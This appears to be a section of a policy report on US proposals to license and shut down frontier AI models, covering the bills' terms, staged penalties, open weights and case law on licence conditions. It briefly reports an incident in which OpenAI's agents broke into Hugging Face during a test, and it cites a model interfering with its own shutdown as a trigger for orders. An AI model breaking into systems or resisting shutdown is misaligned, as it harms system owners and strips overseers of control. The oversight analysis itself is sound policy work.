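Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require the largest AI companies to be able to restrict or shut down their systems. The department could order them to do so after a serious incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

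The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a repeat of it.

A stricter plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government set minimum safety standards and send its own examiners into each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Developers would not need a license as such, but if a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they settled the dispute.

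| Proposal | What the regulator could order | What it could only induce | What happens if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor and give it access | Fixing what the auditor finds | Slow rulemaking uses up part of a three-year ban on state laws about AI development |
| FRONTIER Act | Register; meet minimum rules for frameworks; stop in an emergency | Adopting the assessors' recommendations | Outside assessments don't begin until the government has licensed an assessor; a first emergency order lapses after 45 days |
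| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a way to shut down; use it after an incident | Precautions before release | A company's appeal counts as denied after five days of silence |
| ARI blueprint | Meet minimum standards; accept examiners; stop in an emergency | Safeguards stronger than the standards | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |

Developers have proposed their own systems. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would require a government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Anthropic's plan is closer to a true license because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

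None of this had become law by early December 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to two committees. Trahan had not released the text of her proposed changes on state laws by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version improved on the earlier proposal but still needed critical changes, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

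Lieu's bill was also still in committee in late November. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills expire. If it fails, he can push for it again from the House Democratic leadership, which he joins that month. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about how much of it should be federal.

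One objection to any such power is that officials could use it against companies they dislike. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it a catch that the Trump administration would decide when to use Lieu's kill switch. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection. The Secretary must explain a final order in writing and publish it, and must notify Congress of any emergency order within three days. The bill also makes these orders the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so officials could not use export controls for that purpose, as they did with Fable 5. They could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason.

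The protection is weakest at the start. Under this bill, a provisional order can last 45 days, and unless the developer makes a constitutional claim, no court can review it until a final order follows. Officials could therefore impose a suspension like the 18-day controls on Fable 5 and lift it before a court could review whether it was justified. ARI's 72-hour limit would bring the dispute to court much sooner.

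### Who would need a license

If Congress created a frontier AI license, the license would have to cover internal use as well as release, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

A license also has fixed costs, which favor large firms. If an application costs $50 million to prepare, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while a company with $100 million spends half. The FRONTIER Act therefore imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says this limits the bill to a handful of companies and leaves startups alone, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

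Under these thresholds, a developer that spent $20 billion on a model but had little revenue would escape the outside assessments, however dangerous the model was. The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods keep making capable models cheaper to train. ARI would have the regulator adjust the threshold regularly and eventually define a frontier model by what it can do.

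A license could set fees and paperwork by the developer's size, and safeguards by the model's tested abilities. A startup whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would need the same safeguards as Google would for a model with that ability, but the agency could test the startup's model for free. Large firms would still have an advantage because they have more staff to advise the agency on its standards. ARI accepts that developers should contribute their expertise, but wants the government to make the final decision.

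Developers might also move abroad. A license that covered only training in the United States would encourage this, since a company could train its model elsewhere and sell it to Americans over the internet. If the license also covered sales to American customers, moving would not help a company that wanted those customers. The EU's AI Act works this way, and American developers have largely stayed in the European market. Like any other domestic law, a license could not easily reach a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States.

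### The safety framework and the default standard

An application would begin with the developer's own safety framework. The law has to let the agency judge the framework's quality, or the developer can meet the requirement with very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a barebones framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

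ARI would require a framework to explain how the developer tests for each kind of danger and why those tests are sufficient. The developer would also have to state which test results would make it act, and when it would stop development altogether. An examiner could then compare what the developer did with what it had said it would do.

If the framework was inadequate and the developer did not fix it, the agency would apply a default standard, a fallback it had written in advance after public comment. The standard might require outside tests for hacking and weapons knowledge, strong protection against theft of the model, and a first release limited to vetted customers. It should be mild enough for the agency to apply to a useful model for months, because developers would not take a more drastic one seriously.

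The default standard would also help when the agency is late with a decision. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release its model without a finished evaluation in that case, which gives the agency's critics a reason to keep it understaffed. If a late decision counted as a refusal, the agency could block a model by ignoring the application. A better rule might let the developer release the model after the deadline if it follows the default standard. The public would keep some protection, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for the agency.

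These tools require people who can tell a good framework from a bad one. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the strength of a pre-release review depends on the agency's capacity to finish it. The Great American AI Act draft would give the testing center $100 million a year, and ARI suggests special hiring and pay rules like those of the national laboratories. The task is limited because there are only about five leading developers, and the institute thinks government assessments could therefore be faster and more independent than private ones.

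The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors instead, although ARI says no healthy market for them exists yet. Bullock warns that if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to be the least demanding. ARI would send auditors' fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, and rotate the auditors periodically. Government examiners would still do some reviews so that the agency could check the auditors' work.

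### Limited restrictions or full revocation

After granting a license, the agency would need penalties it could actually use. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several measures short of a shutdown, and a license could arrange them in stages, as bank regulators do with living wills:

| Problem | Restriction |
|---|---|
| The developer misses a report | A daily fine |
| It leaves a safety flaw unfixed for 14 days | Switch off the affected ability, or limit it to vetted customers |
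| The flaw remains after 60 days | Customers go back to the previous version of the model |
| The model poses an immediate danger | Suspension |
| The developer repeatedly and deliberately breaks the rules | Revocation |

Requiring a developer to go back to an earlier version of its model is a particularly useful penalty because the agency could keep it in place for months without much public anger. A hospital that relies on the model would get somewhat worse results but could keep working.

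A worked example shows why the smaller penalties matter. The earlier inequality, c ≤ p × L, leaves out the cost of waiting. Let d be what each day of delay costs the developer, and t the number of extra days it must wait if it refuses the measure. It accepts if

c ≤ p × L + d × t.

Suppose a licensed developer asks to add a new model to its license. The agency wants outside experts to test the model's hacking abilities and wants the developer to fix what they find. The testing and fixes would cost $150 million. The law lets the agency delay the new model for 30 days over such a dispute, and each day of delay costs the developer $4 million. If the developer refuses, it would therefore lose $120 million from the delay, plus any later penalty.

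The agency could threaten to revoke the whole license. Revocation would cost the developer $8 billion, but it would also cut off everyone who uses the developer's existing models, so the developer puts the chance that the agency would follow through at 1 percent. Or the agency could threaten to limit the new model's hacking-related features to vetted customers. That limit would cost the developer only $400 million, but the developer puts the chance that the agency would impose it at 60 percent.

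| Threat | Expected cost of refusing before release | Expected cost of refusing after release |
|---|---|---|
| Full revocation | $80 million + $120 million = $200 million | $80 million |
| Limited restriction | $240 million + $120 million = $360 million | $240 million |

Before release, either threat is enough to obtain the $150 million measure. After release, the cost of delay disappears, and only the limited restriction still works, although the loss it would cause is one-twentieth the size.

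The probabilities in this comparison are invented, but an agency could rely on some more safely than others. After release, the threat of revocation would work if the developer put its chance at 1.9 percent or more. The agency can hardly know whether a developer puts that chance at 1 percent or 2 percent, so it can't tell whether the threat will succeed. The limited restriction works if the developer puts its chance above 37.5 percent, which leaves much more room for error. The agency still needs the power to revoke the license of a developer that ignores every smaller penalty.

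The example also shows how an agency could abuse delay. The cost of delay, d × t, is the same whether or not the agency's demand is sensible. If the agency could hold up the model for 180 days, delay alone would cost $720 million, and officials could use that threat to obtain almost anything, including favors for the administration. A firm limit on t is therefore one of the best protections against favoritism.

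### Duties after release

The license would carry continuing duties, because models change and users find new ways to misuse them. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if someone might be killed or seriously hurt. They would also have to publish a new report before making a major change to a model. Every three months, large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use.

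ARI would add quarterly reports on how far a developer has automated its own AI research, since automation could make models improve faster than the agency can update its standards. The developer would have to report how much computing power it gives to autonomous research and what share of the results a person checks.

The agency could keep some of its leverage after approval by making the license expire every two years. The renewal review would cover only whether the developer had kept its commitments.

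These duties work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't withdraw the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service, so it may not cover a developer that only posts its weights. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing the weights as a major change that requires a new risk assessment. A license could also require a period of hosted use before the weights are released, so that the agency and outside researchers can look for dangers while the developer can still switch the model off.

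Supporters of open models can reply that such a delay would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on free weights, while foreign developers would go on publishing theirs. This is a good argument against delaying a model no more capable than those already available, but it is weaker for the first model with a new dangerous ability, since nobody can get that ability elsewhere yet. Publishing weights may also be protected speech, so the agency would need evidence of a specific danger to defend the delay in court.

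### When others will not cooperate

Some license conditions would depend on a third party, which could block the license, as Suffolk County tried to do with the Shoreham nuclear plant. The law should therefore name a substitute in advance for each of these conditions.

The agency might want a developer's cloud provider to confirm how much computing power the developer used. If the provider refuses, the developer could open its own records to a government inspector. Congress could also order the provider to answer, since the rule against commanding states does not protect companies.

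A state could lawfully refuse to inspect data centers for the license, so federal inspectors would have to be ready to do the work. They should be a more reliable substitute than the one at Shoreham, where an evacuation still depended on the local police.

An outside evaluator might refuse a job because it lacks staff or fears a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors broad immunity from lawsuits, but ARI opposes this where the public relies mainly on the assessors' work. The bill does not provide for a shortage of assessors. If the government never licensed any, the largest developers would never have to undergo the assessments. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do the assessments until private ones were ready.

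### Clear authority from Congress

An agency could not base such a license on a vague statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that EPA could not use a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity from coal to cleaner sources, because Congress had not clearly authorized it to decide such a major question. The question of which AI models Americans may use would probably count as major too.

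*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes creative readings of a statute even riskier. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, but now they must decide for themselves what the law means. The case arose from a rule that made herring fishermen pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute allowed the observers but did not clearly specify who had to pay. A licensing law that required outside evaluators without specifying who pays them could lead to the same dispute.

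Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials might try to refuse a registration until the developer accepted safety conditions. A court would probably reject this, because the bill requires only a form and a fee. Bullock has a similar doubt about the Great American AI Act draft. The testing center might use its general rulemaking power to make developers follow an auditor's advice, but he would rather Congress say so directly.

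Congress can still leave technical details to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may give an agency discretion, as long as the agency stays within the limits of that discretion. A licensing law could state that the agency may refuse a license, list the dangers it may consider and the restrictions it may impose, and let the agency update the tests.

A 2025 Senate bill would let Congress keep more control. According to Biometric Update, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but the change would need a joint resolution of Congress. Requiring that approval would put the agency's authority beyond doubt, but Congress might take years to approve an update the agency needed within weeks.

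### Hearings before and after a penalty

A license holder has more legal protection than an applicant. Courts generally treat an existing license as property, so the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes it away. An applicant has a weaker claim unless the law guarantees a license to everyone who meets certain criteria.

The government may act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had to offer him a prompt one afterwards. New York's procedure was unconstitutional because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided his case.

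A developer could make the same complaint about the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. But the bill guarantees a decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing, and a dangerous AI model threatens more people than a drugged horse, so a court might uphold the procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to defend on this point. A company can ask the department to reconsider, but if the department doesn't respond within five days, the request is denied without explanation, though the company can still go to court.

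The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking the license, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. The stages in the table above fit this rule, since most give the developer time to fix the problem.

The other rule weakens automatic expiry. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. A developer could therefore benefit from a slow review even after breaking its commitments. Congress could prevent this by providing that, if an AI license reaches its expiry date before the agency has decided on renewal, the default standard applies until it decides.

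### Conditions unrelated to the license

What an agency asks for in return for a permit must also stay within the purposes of its statute, even if the statute mentions the "public interest". In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that these words did not let an energy regulator pursue the general welfare by banning job discrimination at the companies it supervised. A company could use this argument against demands like those the FCC made about diversity programs in 2025, although the FCC's powers over broadcasting are broader.

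The Constitution sets a further limit, which the Supreme Court developed in four disputes over land:

| Case | What the government wanted for a building permit | What the Court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Nollan* (1987) | Public access along a private beach | The condition must address the harm that the building would cause |
| *Dolan* (1994) | Land for flood control and a bicycle path | The demand must be roughly proportional to that harm |
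| *Koontz* (2013) | Money to improve public wetlands elsewhere | The same tests apply to money, and when the owner refuses and loses the permit |
| *Sheetz* (2024) | A $23,420 traffic fee | Conditions that a legislature imposes are not exempt |

In *Nollan*, the California Coastal Commission objected that a larger beach house would block the public's view of the ocean from the road. It would permit the house only if the owners let the public walk along the beach behind it. The Court found no nexus between the lost view and that condition, which it compared to a law that bans shouting "fire" in a crowded theater but exempts anyone who pays the state $100.

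It is unclear whether these tests apply outside land use. Supporters of a wider rule argue that an agency can extort money or property with any kind of permit. Opponents reply that the Court was concerned with land in particular, and that *Koontz* stressed the link between the payment and a specific piece of land. Several lower courts have limited the tests to real estate.

Two other cases suggest how the Court might treat an AI license. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that EPA could require a pesticide company to hand over trade secrets to register a product, as long as the company knew the terms in advance. The condition only had to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, which is an easier test to meet than the one in *Nollan*. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government could not require growers to give up part of their raisin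 crop to sell the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that a permit to sell a dangerous pesticide is a valuable government benefit, while selling raisins is not.

A developer would argue that releasing an AI model is like selling raisins, because anyone may do it today without permission. The government would argue that a model that can break into computer networks is more like a pesticide. Clear findings by Congress about the dangers would help the government's case.

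Most safety conditions would avoid this dispute. The land cases apply only where the government would have had to pay for the property if it had ordered the owner to give it up. An order to test a model, report incidents or lock up the weights regulates the developer's conduct without taking its property. A demand for computing power or a share of revenue is much more open to challenge. If an agency made every license conditional on a promise of computing power like the one Anthropic made after the Fable 5 dispute, it would raise the question of whether the land cases apply.

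The government's 2025 deal with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD is an extreme example. That spring, the government had stopped them from selling certain AI chips to China without a license. In August, the companies agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from those sales in return for licenses. President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent and its chief executive had bargained him down.

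Export licenses are meant to keep dangerous technology away from adversaries. If the chips would help China's military, Nvidia's payment did not change that, and if they were harmless, the government had no security reason to restrict them. Much like the $100 in the Court's example, the money did nothing to reduce the danger that justified the license.

The deal also had more specific legal problems, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay. The companies had good reason to agree and not to sue, since 85 percent of the revenue was far better than none. Hardly anyone else had standing to challenge the deal.

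In January 2026 the administration changed its method by putting a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including some that pass through on their way to China. It could then collect the money as an import duty without charging for the license. An AI licensing law could prevent such deals by banning any payment beyond the cost of review, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act sets its registration fee.
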